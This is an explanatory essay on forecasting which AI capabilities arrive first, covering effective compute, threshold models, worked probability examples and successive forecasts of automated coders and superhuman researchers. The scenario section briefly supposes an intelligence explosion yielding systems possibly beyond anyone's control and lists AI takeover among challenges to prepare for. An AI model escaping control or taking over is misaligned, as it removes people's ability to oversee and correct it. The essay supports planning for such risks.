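# Forecasting which AI capabilities arrive first: compute, infrastructure and bias

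## What it means for one AI capability to arrive before another

Most forecasts about artificial intelligence (AI) give a date, such as the year in which a program will write software as well as an experienced engineer, or the year in which taxis will have no drivers. A forecast of order gives only a sequence, for example that AI will match experienced engineers at writing software before taxis become driverless. Anyone who decides what to prepare for first is relying on a forecast of order, usually without having written it down.

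### Capability, arrival and order

A capability is a kind of task that an AI system can do to a stated standard, at a stated cost and with a stated reliability. For example, "translation" is too vague to count, but translating a German contract into English for a tenth of a translator's fee, with no more errors than the translator makes, is specific enough. Measurements taken during training cannot replace testing a system on such tasks. Jared Kaplan, chief science officer of the AI developer Anthropic, points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that pretraining loss, a score for how well a raw language model compresses text, does not depend on the later stage of reinforcement learning. Models learn to solve science problems and write code in that later stage, so two models with the same loss could differ a good deal in what they can do.

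A capability arrives on the date it meets a stated test. The three common tests are whether someone has demonstrated the capability once, whether it has become affordable, and whether people use it at scale. One capability arrives before another if it meets the same test earlier.

The date when AI could drive a car depends heavily on which milestone counts as arrival. In 1995 a van from Carnegie Mellon University steered itself almost all the way from Pittsburgh to San Diego, with a person working the pedals. Ten years later five vehicles with nobody aboard finished a 212-kilometre desert course in a race organised by the US military's research agency. Waymo opened paid driverless rides to the public in Phoenix in 2020, and its service had reached 14 cities by September 2026, according to *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026). Driverless cars are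 still some way from common use. California's regulator counted a record 1,528,823 driverless rides that same month, or about one for every 25 residents, according to *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026).

Language models gained a second capability, answering questions on most subjects in fluent and mostly correct prose, between 2020 and 2022. OpenAI began to charge for its chatbot ChatGPT in 2023. By December 2025 about a billion people were using chatbots at least once a week, according to *Which type of transformative AI will come first?*, an essay by Forethought, a research organisation that studies how to handle rapid progress in AI.

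| Test of arrival | Driving a car | Answering questions in prose | Which came first |
|---|---|---|---|
| First demonstration | 2005, with nobody aboard | 2020–2022 | Driving |
| Paid service to the public | 2020 | 2023 | Driving |
| Common use | Not by late 2026 | By 2025 | Answering questions |

Whether self-driving or chatbots arrived first depends on what counts as arrival. Driving came first by fifteen years or more under one definition and by about three years under another. Under a third, chatbots have arrived and driving has not.

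There has long been a lag between the first demonstration of a capability and an affordable version. In an analysis of efficiency gains between 2012 and 2019, OpenAI described some AI research as happening in two stages. Researchers first use a great deal of computation to achieve a new capability, then refine it so that it is much cheaper to deploy.

### What a capability needs

Models trained with more arithmetic operations can generally do more. Researchers also keep finding better algorithms and data, so the same number of operations produces a more capable model each year. Effective compute combines the two effects by multiplying the number of training operations by the gain in efficiency since some reference year. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives essentially this definition.

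Suppose a developer trains a model with ten times the computation of last year's model, using methods that have become six times as efficient. The new model has 10 × 6 = 60 times the effective compute, meaning that the developer would have needed 60 times the computation to get the same result with last year's methods. Forecasters often count such growth in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. A factor of 100 is two orders of magnitude, and a factor of 60 is about 1.8 orders of magnitude.

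*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) gives a sixfold yearly gain in efficiency as its main estimate, where a gain can mean less computation for the same capability or more capability for the same computation. This figure is realistic but uncertain. Epoch AI gives a range of 2 to 50, depending on the family of models. The gain also varies with the size of the training run. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compared the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with an older design called the LSTM. The transformer was about 6 times as efficient in small training runs and 26 times as efficient in runs thirty times larger. Effective compute is therefore a useful common scale, but the multiplier used to calculate it varies.

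A capability's training requirement is the effective compute at which the capability is first reached. Nobody knows this amount in advance, so forecasters have to express it as a probability distribution, and estimating that distribution is a subject in itself.

Which capability arrives first can also depend on how much computation is used after training. James Tillman, in Forethought's *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling* (2026), describes recent models that keep improving when a user applies far more computation to a task than the model ever used on one task in training. Tillman expects the most impressive capabilities to advance faster if using 100 or 10,000 times as much computation makes economic sense. A laboratory with a large budget could then demonstrate a capability years before an ordinary customer could pay for it. The order in which capabilities are first demonstrated would differ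 more from the order in which they become affordable.

Compute infrastructure is the chips, power and data centres used to train and run AI. Complementary infrastructure is the other equipment and facilities a capability needs to have any effect in the world, such as robots, laboratories, factories or vehicles. A program that checks tax returns needs only data centres, while one that drives also needs a fleet of cars. A shortage of chips affects every capability, though not equally, whereas a shortage of robots holds back only those that need robots.

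### Why order matters apart from dates

The order in which capabilities arrive can be easier to get right than the dates. If one capability needs ten times as much effective compute as another, it arrives a year later if effective compute grows tenfold a year, and about two years and one month later if effective compute grows threefold a year. Two forecasters who disagree widely about the pace of AI can still agree on the sequence, because a mistake about the pace moves both dates in the same direction.

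The more practical reason is that whatever comes early changes the world in which everything else arrives. Forethought's *The first type of transformative AI?* (2025), the website version of the essay that supplied the chatbot figure, makes this case. It discusses transformations, meaning large changes that AI makes in society, such as faster medical research, mass unemployment or widespread access to dangerous knowledge. In the terms above, a transformation is close to a capability in use at scale. Early transformations affect who has power, what people think of AI and what tools they have, so a plan that suits today's world may not suit the world in which people carry it out. Lizka, who wrote the essay with Owen Cotton-Barratt and Oliver Sourbut, argued in a forum post that if earlier systems do change these conditions, most preparation for advanced AI could end up close to worthless. Lizka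 considers progress in forecasting the order at least as important as progress in forecasting the dates.

The three writers sketch three paths to show how much the preparation would differ.

In what Forethought calls a silent intelligence explosion, AI has little effect on the world until a breakthrough sets off a loop in which AI systems do AI research, producing better systems that do the research faster still. Extremely advanced systems, possibly beyond anyone's control, then arrive in a world with much the same institutions as now. For this path, Forethought would put effort into automating safety research and perhaps into preparing a coordinated slowdown. Most other problems could wait until superintelligent AI can help with them.

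If a turbocharged economy arrives before the intelligence explosion, AI agents take on larger and larger tasks in many industries, and people learn by trial and error how to manage them. Research speeds up everywhere but still needs humans. Some people become enormously rich, and many lose their jobs. By the time the intelligence explosion comes, AI is a far bigger political issue and other people may be in charge. Plans that depend on serious political will are then more realistic, and so is the worry that governments will fall behind private groups or be taken over. The skill to acquire in advance is using huge amounts of automated mental labour well.

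In another scenario, epistemic tools come first. These tools help people find out what is true and decide together what to do. People build AI into search, social platforms and collective decisions until it works in the background. Those with the right systems understand the strategic situation better than anyone can today, and large-scale coordination may become possible. Forethought would start now on ambitious plans for coordination and rely less on plans that need today's decision-making processes to stay the same. It would also study how such tools could mislead the people who trust them. A reader of Lizka's post added that a government with authoritarian leanings might get the tools first and use its better insight to make its power permanent. Lizka agreed that unequal access was a real concern.

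The situation in late 2026 does not match any one of these sketches. Anthropic was developing its AI systems about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to a monitoring group's analysis covered in Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026). This might be what the start of an intelligence explosion looks like, but it is hardly a silent one, since a billion people use chatbots. The doubled pace also does not settle whether AI progress will become self-sustaining. According to Epoch AI, that would require that doubling all research effort to date more than double the efficiency of AI software, and the published estimates it reviewed fall on both sides of that threshold.

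### Planning only for the largest change

Forethought argues that people who would prepare only for artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches humans across the full range of mental work, are already betting on the order in which capabilities arrive, roughly the silent path. That bet might be sound if AGI came so quickly that nothing else had time to spread, or if the few people now working on AI risk had unusual influence in that case because hardly anyone else would be paying attention.

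Forethought argues against the first ground that today's systems already look close to powering important changes, and that technology rarely advances in large jumps. Adoption can also be quick once a product is cheap and reliable enough. Smartphones, navigation apps and automated translation, all mentioned in the footnotes to the newsletter version, each went from niche to widespread in under a decade. Some tools do not need many users, since a few journalists who consult an automated forecaster can inform everyone who reads them. The argument is good for software but weaker for anything that needs its own machines, because navigation apps and automated translation spread on devices that people already had.

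The reply on influence is weaker. The writers think the other paths also offer extra influence, and the interventions people propose for the silent path often seem underwhelming to them, which they admit is a subjective judgement. They also suspect that the silent path gets too much attention because it is easier to picture than a world that AI has already remade, which would mean that many people's views about order rest on what they can easily imagine.

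Forethought suggests five factors for working out the order in which technologies will arrive. They include technical requirements, such as whether there is a shorter route to the same result, and attention and investment, which covers who is already pushing for the technology, who will have a reason to, and who might resist. Another is time-to-transformation, the lag between when a technology works and when it changes the world. Comparison means checking whether one technology makes it likely that another already exists. A forecaster can sometimes be nearly certain about this. If running a chemistry laboratory alone includes writing its control software, the ability to write that software cannot arrive later than the ability to run the laboratory, provided the test is the same for both.

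The last factor is deliberate effort. Funders and engineers can speed up one technology relative to another, and the writers would generally like to see epistemic tools early. The order is therefore partly a choice, and a forecast that people believe may help cause or prevent the sequence it predicts. Forethought doesn't weight the five factors or assign probabilities to the three paths. The writers say they are more confident that the question matters than they are in any answer.

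### Likelihood, harm and priority

People often confuse three questions about a future capability: how soon it is likely to arrive, how much harm it would do, and how much we should prepare for it now. Only the first requires forecasting the order in which capabilities will arrive.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes safety frameworks in which AI developers name in advance the capabilities that would pose intolerable risks without enough safeguards. A standard entry is helping people with basic technical training to make and use biological or chemical weapons. Developers list this capability because of the harm it could cause, so its inclusion doesn't indicate whether it will arrive before or after, say, the ability to run a company's accounts.

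Priority depends on likelihood, harm and other factors as well as order of arrival. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) first lists many challenges, from AI takeover to the governance of space, and discusses in a separate section when challenges can be deferred. Forethought sees some reason to favour early changes. Only people alive before the first transformation can work on it in advance, they can predict it better than later ones, and huge amounts of AI labour may eventually far exceed any work they do now on the later ones. But small changes tend to come before big ones, and work on some late problems needs to start early.

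A capability that arrives later can be more urgent to prepare for. In a hypothetical case, one capability will arrive in a year, and preparing for it would take six months. Another, equally harmful, will arrive in four years, but preparing for it would take six years. Work on the first can wait six months, while work on the second should have begun two years ago.

Mixing up these questions is one source of bias, a systematic error that moves a forecast in one direction for reasons unrelated to when the capability will arrive. It is easy to make this mistake with mitigation, which is anything that reduces the harm a capability can do once it exists. If nobody knows how to mitigate a capability, that is a strong reason to start working on mitigation today, but it isn't evidence that the capability will arrive sooner.

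## Ranking capabilities by the effective compute they need

The most common reason for expecting one capability before another is that the first needs less effective compute. A short model makes this reasoning explicit and shows which facts determine the order of arrival and which affect only the dates.

### The threshold model

Let E(t) be the largest amount of effective compute that any developer has used to train a single AI model by time t. Training a model with capability A requires effective compute R_A, and capability B requires R_B. Each capability arrives when E(t) reaches its requirement. Arrival means first demonstration, since this forecasting model doesn't include prices or customers. As long as E(t) keeps growing, it reaches the lower requirement first, so A arrives before B exactly when R_A is smaller than R_B.

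The growth rate of effective compute affects when two capabilities arrive, but not which arrives first. If capabilities A and B require effective compute r_A and r_B orders of magnitude above today's frontier, and effective compute grows by g orders of magnitude a year, then A arrives after r_A / g years and B after r_B / g years. The gap between them is (r_B − r_A) / g years, so doubling g halves it.

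The order doesn't depend on steady growth either. Suppose A is the ability to do AI research, and its arrival doubles g. That halves the wait from A to B, but B still arrives second. If growth stops between the two requirements, B never arrives.

This is convenient because growth rates are hard to predict. In the Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) multiply three yearly trends: 1.5 times as much computation per dollar, 2.5 times as much investment and 3 times the algorithmic efficiency. The product is 11.25, which they round down to tenfold growth in effective compute a year. They warn that the true rate could be much higher or lower.

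Trends like these also break. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) examines OpenAI's figures for METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do. On a logarithmic scale, the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. Anyone who had used the old trend to predict dates would have had to revise them, but could have kept a ranking of capabilities by their requirements.

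### An example with two capabilities

In this example, capability A is drafting contracts that a lawyer would sign without changes, and capability B is designing a computer chip that passes every test in simulation. Both need only computers. The forecaster's best guess, invented for this example, is that A needs 2 orders of magnitude more effective compute than today's frontier and B needs 3. Neither guess is precise, so the forecaster gives each requirement a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 order of magnitude. For A, that means about a two-in-three chance that the true requirement is between 10 and 1,000 times today's frontier.

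A comes first if the difference r_B − r_A is positive. This difference has a mean of 3 − 2 = 1 and, if the errors in the two guesses are independent, a standard deviation of √(1² + 1²), or about 1.41. Zero is then 1 / 1.41 ≈ 0.71 standard deviations below the mean, so the probability that A comes first is about 0.76.

Independent errors are unlikely in practice, because a forecaster who underestimates how well models learn will probably put both requirements too high. If 80% of the variance in each error comes from a shared source, the errors have a correlation of 0.8. Subtracting one requirement from the other removes the shared part, leaving a variance of 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.4 and a standard deviation of about 0.63. Zero is now 1.58 standard deviations below the mean, so A comes first with probability about 0.94.

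| Growth in effective compute | Correlation of errors | Mean wait for A | Mean wait for B | Probability that A comes first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tenfold a year | 0 | 2 years | 3 years | 0.76 |
| Tenfold a year | 0.8 | 2 years | 3 years | 0.94 |
| About threefold a year (half the rate on the log scale) | 0 | 4 years | 6 years | 0.76 |
| About threefold a year (half the rate on the log scale) | 0.8 | 4 years | 6 years | 0.94 |

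The forecaster can be confident about the order and still be uncertain about the dates. At tenfold growth, the 80% range for A's arrival is from about nine months to three years and three months from now, regardless of the correlation.

The result depends on some assumptions. Shared errors cancel completely only if they move both requirements by the same amount. If chip design is less familiar and its requirement has a standard deviation of 2 instead of 1, the probability at a correlation of 0.8 falls from 0.94 to 0.77. The bell curves also assume that enough training would produce either capability. If there is a 10% chance that no amount of training would produce contract drafting, and no such chance for chip design, the probability falls from 0.94 to 0.85.

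Developers also have to pursue each capability. A laboratory that has enough effective compute for contract drafting but never trains or tests a model on contracts will not demonstrate the capability. Both capabilities must also draw on the same effective compute, and this assumption is the most likely to fail.

### Where the requirements come from

Forecasters first estimated how much compute AI would need by comparing computers with the brain. Hans Moravec, a robotics researcher, based his forecasts on the number of operations the brain performs each second. In 1988 he predicted human-level AI by 2010, then in 1999 he moved the date to 2040. Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg used the same approach in about 2000 and predicted it would arrive in the late 2020s. This history appears in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group.

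In 2020, Ajeya Cotra's report on "biological anchors" shifted the comparison from the compute needed to run a brain to the compute needed to train one. It gave a median date of 2050 for transformative AI. *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* (Davidson, 2023) breaks the method into three parts. The first is a probability distribution for the number of operations that training would take with 2020 algorithms, including some probability that no number is enough. The second is the yearly fall in that requirement as algorithms improve, and the third is the growth of the largest training runs. Lowering the requirement tenfold has the same effect on the date as raising effective compute tenfold, so this is the threshold model with efficiency gains counted as a lower requirement instead of as more effective compute.

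In Cotra's method, the order in which capabilities arrive depends partly on horizon length, the amount of experience a model needs before one training sample shows whether it did well. Predicting the next word gives this feedback almost at once, while learning to run a business might take a year of simulated or real experience per sample. The method multiplies the training requirement by the horizon length, so moving from one second of experience per sample to one year (about 31.5 million seconds) adds about 7.5 orders of magnitude. If effective compute grew tenfold a year, a capability with a one-year horizon would arrive about seven and a half years later than an otherwise identical one with a one-second horizon.

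The multiplication assumes that a model has to learn a long task from scratch through long samples. If that held for every task, horizon length would far outweigh most other differences between capabilities. But a model that learns most of what it needs from shorter tasks would need much less extra compute.

Davidson, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, replaced the single requirement with a range. It runs from the effective compute needed to train AI that can readily do 20% of cognitive tasks to the amount needed for 100%, with tasks weighted by their economic value in 2022. Davidson's best guess was that 100% would take 10,000 times as much as 20%, or 4 orders of magnitude more, and the model interpolates the requirements for the percentages in between.

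Estimates of this gap vary widely. The human brain has about three times as many synapses as a chimpanzee's, and Davidson estimates that making an AI model three times as large would take only ten times the training computation. If chimpanzees could not do 20% of human tasks even with training, the whole gap might be only one order of magnitude. But the gap could be larger, because AI systems have much larger advantages in some tasks than in others. Language models seemed likely to solve some benchmarks with about 4 orders of magnitude less training computation than others, and Davidson expected tasks across the whole economy to vary more than benchmarks do. The chimpanzee comparison is weak evidence about the gap because it treats intelligence as one-dimensional, while the gap exists mainly because tasks differ.

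Davidson's slides, *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?*, convert the gap into years as in the two-capability example, dividing its size in orders of magnitude by the number crossed each year. A gap of 3.5 orders of magnitude, crossed at 1.3 a year, takes about 3 years. In the aggressive case, a gap of 1 order crossed at 2 a year takes six months, and in the conservative case, a gap of 8 orders crossed at half an order a year takes 16 years.

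The order in which capabilities arrive partly determines how fast they arrive. If AI can do the tasks of AI research early in the sequence, later capabilities arrive sooner and closer together. Davidson guessed that automating 20% of the cognitive tasks in AI research would speed up that research by a factor of about 1.3, and automating 40% by about 1.8. In simulations, automating AI research cut the time from 20% to 100% automation by a factor of about 2.5.

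Davidson's model gives the gap in effective compute between the easiest and hardest tasks to automate, but it does not specify which tasks are in the first 20%. A forecaster still needs a separate argument for placing accountancy nearer the easy end or the hard end. The same is true of GATE, Epoch AI's economic model, which builds on Davidson's. GATE keeps the brain-based method for estimating the compute requirement and also models how AI speeds up its own development.

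These estimates are now mostly of historical interest. Davidson's model originally gave 2040 for AGI, but computation and algorithms both improved faster than Davidson expected. Updating the inputs moves the median to the late 2020s or early 2030s. GATE's median settings give 2034.

### What replaced the brain

The AI Futures Project argued in December 2025 that tests of real models had become better evidence than comparisons with the brain. Its *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* starts from METR's time horizon, the length of software task, measured in human working time, that a model completes with 50% probability. The forecasters extend the trend in time horizons and estimate the horizon needed for an automated coder, a system that could replace a company's entire coding staff. They then relate the trend to effective compute to estimate how much effective compute training such a system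 would take. In their forecasting model, growth can also slow when money, chips or energy run short, and speed up as AI does more of the research.

Two forecast revisions in April 2026 show the difference between faster growth in effective compute and a lower requirement for one capability. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) report that Kokotajlo's median date for an automated coder had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, partly because time horizons seemed to be doubling every 4 months rather than the 5.5 Kokotajlo had previously assumed. If that reflects faster growth in effective compute, it brings every capability forward without changing their order. After seeing how good Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 was, Kokotajlo also cut the time horizon that an automated coder would need, at 80% reliability, from three years of human work to one. With a four-month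 doubling time, this cut brings the date forward by about six months. It applies only to coding, so it could move coding ahead of another capability.

By August the group trusted time horizons somewhat less. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) admit that nobody knows which horizon corresponds to an automated coder, or whether any finite horizon does. People also disagree about how quickly horizons should lengthen as effective compute grows, and this can change the forecast substantially.

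The forecasters therefore added two other ways to set the requirement, revenue and coding uplift, and preferred coding uplift. Uplift is the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at the leading companies. The forecasters find how long uplift minus one takes to double, then extend the trend to the level expected of an automated coder. If engineers work 1.5 times as fast with AI, uplift minus one is 0.5. One doubling makes them twice as fast, and another makes them three times as fast.

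The forecast dates moved again in November, after METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate, mostly because of AI. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, now all expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. A company would choose such a system, working without human researchers, over the world's best human researchers working without AI. In August, Kokotajlo had the earliest forecast of the group, and he gave only a 50% chance of such a system before 2029. Cotra has also moved from comparisons with the brain to measurements. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, interprets METR's findings as showing that Anthropic has already crossed its own threshold for dramatic acceleration.

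All these revisions still predicted that the automated coder would arrive before the superhuman researcher. This is only weak evidence that forecasts of order hold up better than forecasts of dates, because replacing researchers includes doing their coding, so the order was almost true by definition.

The newer methods improve forecasts for coding, where there are many measurements, but are much less informative about other capabilities. The AI Futures Project calculates its general milestones only very roughly from progress in AI research. These models include no comparable trend of uplift among lawyers or chip designers that could be extended to forecast whether contract drafting will arrive before chip design.

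### Whether effective compute is one quantity

Researchers measure efficiency gains on particular tests. If a new method reaches last year's score with a third of the computation, they record a threefold gain, but the same method might give a tenfold gain on another test, or none. If so, each capability has its own E(t), which combines training computation, the same for all capabilities in a given model, with an efficiency gain that may differ between them.

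Chip design can arrive first in the example if its algorithms improve faster than those for contract drafting. Davidson's slides give effective compute growth over the previous decade as about 0.6 orders of magnitude a year from larger training runs and 0.4 from better algorithms, or 1 in total. Suppose those rates hold for contract drafting, but algorithms for chip design improve by 1.2 orders a year because a simulator can check each design and developers get good at training on the results. Effective compute for chip design then grows by 1.8 orders a year, so chip design arrives after 3 / 1.8 ≈ 1.7 years, ahead of contract drafting at 2 years. With errors correlated at 0.8, the probability that contract drafting comes first drops from 0.94 to about 0.30.

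When each capability has its own growth rate g, the rates no longer cancel, and A comes first only if r_A / g_A is smaller than r_B / g_B. In the example, chip design and contracts would arrive at the same time if effective compute for chip design grew by 1.5 orders of magnitude a year. Algorithms would then have to become eight times as efficient each year at chip design, compared with two and a half times at contracts.

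Nobody has measured these rates for a long list of capabilities, but several findings suggest that they differ. The clearest findings concern reinforcement learning, the later training stage that pretraining loss leaves out. Lorica (2026) points out in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on a general index of capabilities. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), a summary of Kaplan's figures, shows a similar pattern for Claude Sonnet 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7, which had almost identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140. GPT-4.5 had a better loss than o3 but scored only 137.

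Effective compute estimated from pretraining loss would therefore have ranked some of these models as equals and others in the wrong order. But an index that combines many tests cannot show whether o3 improved equally at everything. It probably improved more at some skills than others, because this stage of training targets particular skills.

Exam results come closer to measuring separate capabilities. In Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?*, Ryan Greenblatt compared GPT-3.5 with GPT-4, which had perhaps 10 to 30 times as much effective compute. GPT-4 scored higher by 1.4 standard deviations of human scores on the verbal part of the GRE, a test for graduate school applicants, and by 1.2 on the LSAT, a test for American law school applicants. The improvement was only 0.5 on the reading and mathematics parts of the SAT, a test for college applicants. The same increase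 in effective compute produced nearly three times as much improvement on the verbal GRE as on the SAT. Different groups of people take these exams, so part of the variation may come from differences between the test-takers.

Greenblatt mainly considers what happens once AI matches the best humans. From that point, Greenblatt estimates that each further tenfold gain in effective compute could allow three times as many copies of the AI, each running 1.25 times as fast and about 1.2 standard deviations more skilled. Greenblatt calls the post speculative and puts huge error bars on the skill estimate.

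Even so, the mix shows that how much more effective compute a capability needs depends on what is missing. With this mix, a company would need about two orders of magnitude more to run ten times as many copies for the same money, and about ten orders of magnitude more to make each copy think ten times as fast. Developers could favor speed more, but they would then give up copies or skill. Greenblatt also expects that by the time AI competes with experts across a whole profession, it will be far better than humans at some parts of it.

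Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no measure of AI capability has equal steps, as the Celsius scale does. A ten-point rise on an index may be a large improvement at one end and a small one at the other. This is a reason to doubt that capability rises by a fixed number of standard deviations per order of magnitude of compute. It is less of a problem for ranking capabilities, which requires only a pass or a fail on a stated test.

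Better data is another likely source of uneven gains, since better collections of computer code would presumably help with programming more than with contract law. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained models using combinations of the public data and published methods of each year from 2019 to 2025. Data improvements made training 12 times as efficient, while improvements to the models themselves made it 3.7 times as efficient. The experiment did not test whether gains differ by subject, because it used an average of ten fairly easy benchmarks. Its training runs were also about ten million times smaller than a large modern run of 10²⁶ operations.

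### Gains that depend on scale

Some efficiency gains depend on the size of the training run, which is a separate problem and matters less for the order in which capabilities arrive. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson 2025), a guest article for Epoch AI, divides innovations into compute-independent ones, which help at any size, and compute-dependent ones, which do little or hurt in small models but can bring gains of 10 to 50 times or more in large ones. Josephson's team at the University of Chicago combined three compute-independent innovations in a language model with 165 million parameters and needed about 3.5 times less computation to reach the same loss. Josephson attributes perhaps 99% of past gains to compute-dependent innovations, above all the transformer. The evidence for this split comes from one small model and a reading of the literature, and the gains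 are measured in pretraining loss, not in what models can do.

When efficiency gains depend on scale, the size of the multiplier depends on the scale at which it is measured. Davidson (2026) illustrates this with invented numbers in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* A company trains a model with 10²⁵ operations in 2025 and another with 3 × 10²⁵ in 2026. Matching the newer model with the 2025 algorithms would have taken 10²⁶ operations, so the efficiency gain looks like a factor of 3.3. But at the size of the 2025 run, the 2025 algorithms might need only 2.5 times as much computation to match the 2026 algorithms.

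A forecaster who uses the wrong figure will get the dates wrong. The error won't change the predicted order if both capabilities come from the largest training runs and the gain at that size is the same for both. E(t) then follows a different curve, but the same curve still applies to both capabilities. The order is less reliable for affordable versions of the capabilities, because cheap models are small and may not benefit from the largest gains.

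### When algorithms outweigh computation

Uneven gains from algorithms matter more as algorithms account for more of the growth in effective compute. If that growth came only from larger training runs, it would be the same for every capability and the threshold model would hold exactly. Kaplan writes that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in capabilities in recent years. Radar Digital reports that Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, including some that set benchmark records. That total includes reinforcement learning, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a forum post that cites a clarification on Twitter. Vladimir Nesov commented there that "most" leaves room for the very largest models to have used more.

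Computation still matters. Anthropic's bill for compute and infrastructure was almost $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, and its compute spending is growing about fourfold a year, according to Josh You in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. This spending covers experiments and serving customers as well as the final training runs. If Josephson is right that the best algorithms can be identified only at large scale, much of the algorithmic progress has itself depended on computation. A laboratory's choice of experiments may then determine which capabilities benefit from that progress.

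The modest size of these training runs also casts doubt on the older compute requirements. Davidson's median requirement for AI that could do all cognitive work was 10³⁶ operations with 2020 algorithms. With six years of efficiency gains at the sixfold yearly rate mentioned earlier, a run of 10²⁶ operations in 2026 is equivalent to about 5 × 10³⁰ operations with 2020 algorithms, or about 1/200,000 of that requirement. Yet Lifland and colleagues give a 35–65% chance that AI will surpass top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks before 2028.

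If they are even roughly right, the brain-based requirement was far too high, or efficiency at the tasks that matter has grown much faster than sixfold a year. Lowering every requirement by the same factor would not change the order, but faster gains in coding and research could, because contract drafting may not have had similar gains.

OpenAI's recent acceleration raises the same doubt. According to Radar Digital, progress on general measures of capability has not sped up nearly as much as progress on the company's pretraining loss, and researchers have not agreed on the reason. OpenAI measured the loss on text from its own codebase, as Cotra and colleagues note, so part of the acceleration could be specific to code.

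Tillman describes models that keep improving when they use more computation on a task than they used on any one task in training. For such models, the training compute a capability requires also depends on the computation budget for each task at the time of use. A model that fails at chip design with an hour of computation might succeed with a thousand hours of trying designs and simulating them. Contract drafting has no simulator, so the same thousand hours might add little. Chip design could therefore arrive before contract drafting if the budget is large, but after it if the budget is small.

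The larger the gap between two requirements, the less all this should worry a forecaster. A gap of one order of magnitude, as in the example, is too small to rely on unless there is some reason to think both capabilities benefit from the same research. A gap of four orders, the spread Davidson saw between language benchmarks, is much safer. If contract drafting needed 2 more orders of magnitude and chip design needed 6, effective compute for chip design would have to grow three times as fast on the log scale to catch up. If training runs grew at the same rate as before, its algorithms would have to become about 250 times as efficient every year.

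## Why some tasks need less compute than others

A forecaster who ranks capabilities by their training requirements has to explain why, for example, drafting a contract should need less effective compute than designing a chip. If no model has shown a capability yet, there is no trend to extend, so most of the evidence has to come from the task itself. Researchers have proposed four features that matter: how strongly evolution shaped the skill in people, how many recorded examples exist, how easy it is to check a result, and how much of the skill is unwritten. Forecasters more commonly ask how hard the task is for a person, but this method works badly.

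### Difficulty for people

Erdil (2024), in *Moravec's paradox and its implications*, concludes that a task's difficulty for humans is at best weakly correlated with its difficulty for AI. The paper compares multiplying large numbers with outlining objects in pictures. Computers could multiply two ten-digit numbers in the 1950s, which almost nobody can do in their head. They didn't match people at outlining objects until the 2010s, though a small child can point to every cat in a photograph.

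*Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021) treats the belief that "easy things are easy and hard things are hard" as a fallacy that has influenced AI research from the start. People are mostly unaware of how complex their own thinking is. Recognising a cup feels easier than long division, but that feeling doesn't measure how much computation the brain does. The essay gives the example of charades, a game people find easy but that was far beyond AI in 2021, which needs acting, language and a sense of what other people are thinking. AI could write fluent prose by 2022, well before robots could act out a film title, so the skills that people find easy don't all arrive together.

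Human difficulty is also a narrow scale. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) gives the example of Magnus Carlsen, the former world chess champion, who is good at chess only compared with other humans. The gap between a beginner and Carlsen may be a small part of the range machines can cover, even though it looks enormous to a chess player.

### What evolution optimised

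In the 1980s, Hans Moravec noticed that computers could reach adult level at draughts or intelligence tests but could hardly match a one-year-old at seeing and moving, an observation now known as Moravec's paradox. He explained it in his 1988 book *Mind Children*, quoted in *On logic and generative AI* (2024), by arguing that the sensory and motor parts of the brain hold a billion years of experience of how to survive. He called deliberate reasoning "the thinnest veneer of human thought" and believed it depends on these older parts of the brain.

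In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, Moravec (1998) rated people at less than one instruction a second when they do general-purpose calculation, so a machine could beat them at arithmetic with almost no computing power. Matching the retina takes far more. The retina detects edges and motion at about a million points, ten times a second, and a robot vision program needs about 100 instructions for each detection, which comes to a billion instructions a second. The whole brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so matching it would take about 100 trillion instructions a second.

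Chess falls between the two. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, processed moves at the equivalent of 3 trillion instructions a second, about a thirtieth of the estimate for the brain. Moravec compared growing computer performance to water rising over a landscape of human abilities. Arithmetic and memorisation are in the lowlands, chess and theorem proving are in the foothills, and locomotion, hand-eye coordination and social interaction are on the highest peaks. He expected the water to cover the peaks by about the middle of this century.

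These estimates measure the computation needed to perform a skill, whereas a training requirement is the computation needed to learn it. Erdil's version of the argument deals with learning. The human genome holds about 400 megabytes of information by Erdil's estimate, while storing the strength of each of the brain's 100 trillion connections would take about 100 terabytes, 250,000 times as much. Evolution therefore cannot have encoded what a brain knows in its genes. It could only design the brain's layout and its way of learning, and each person has to learn the rest.

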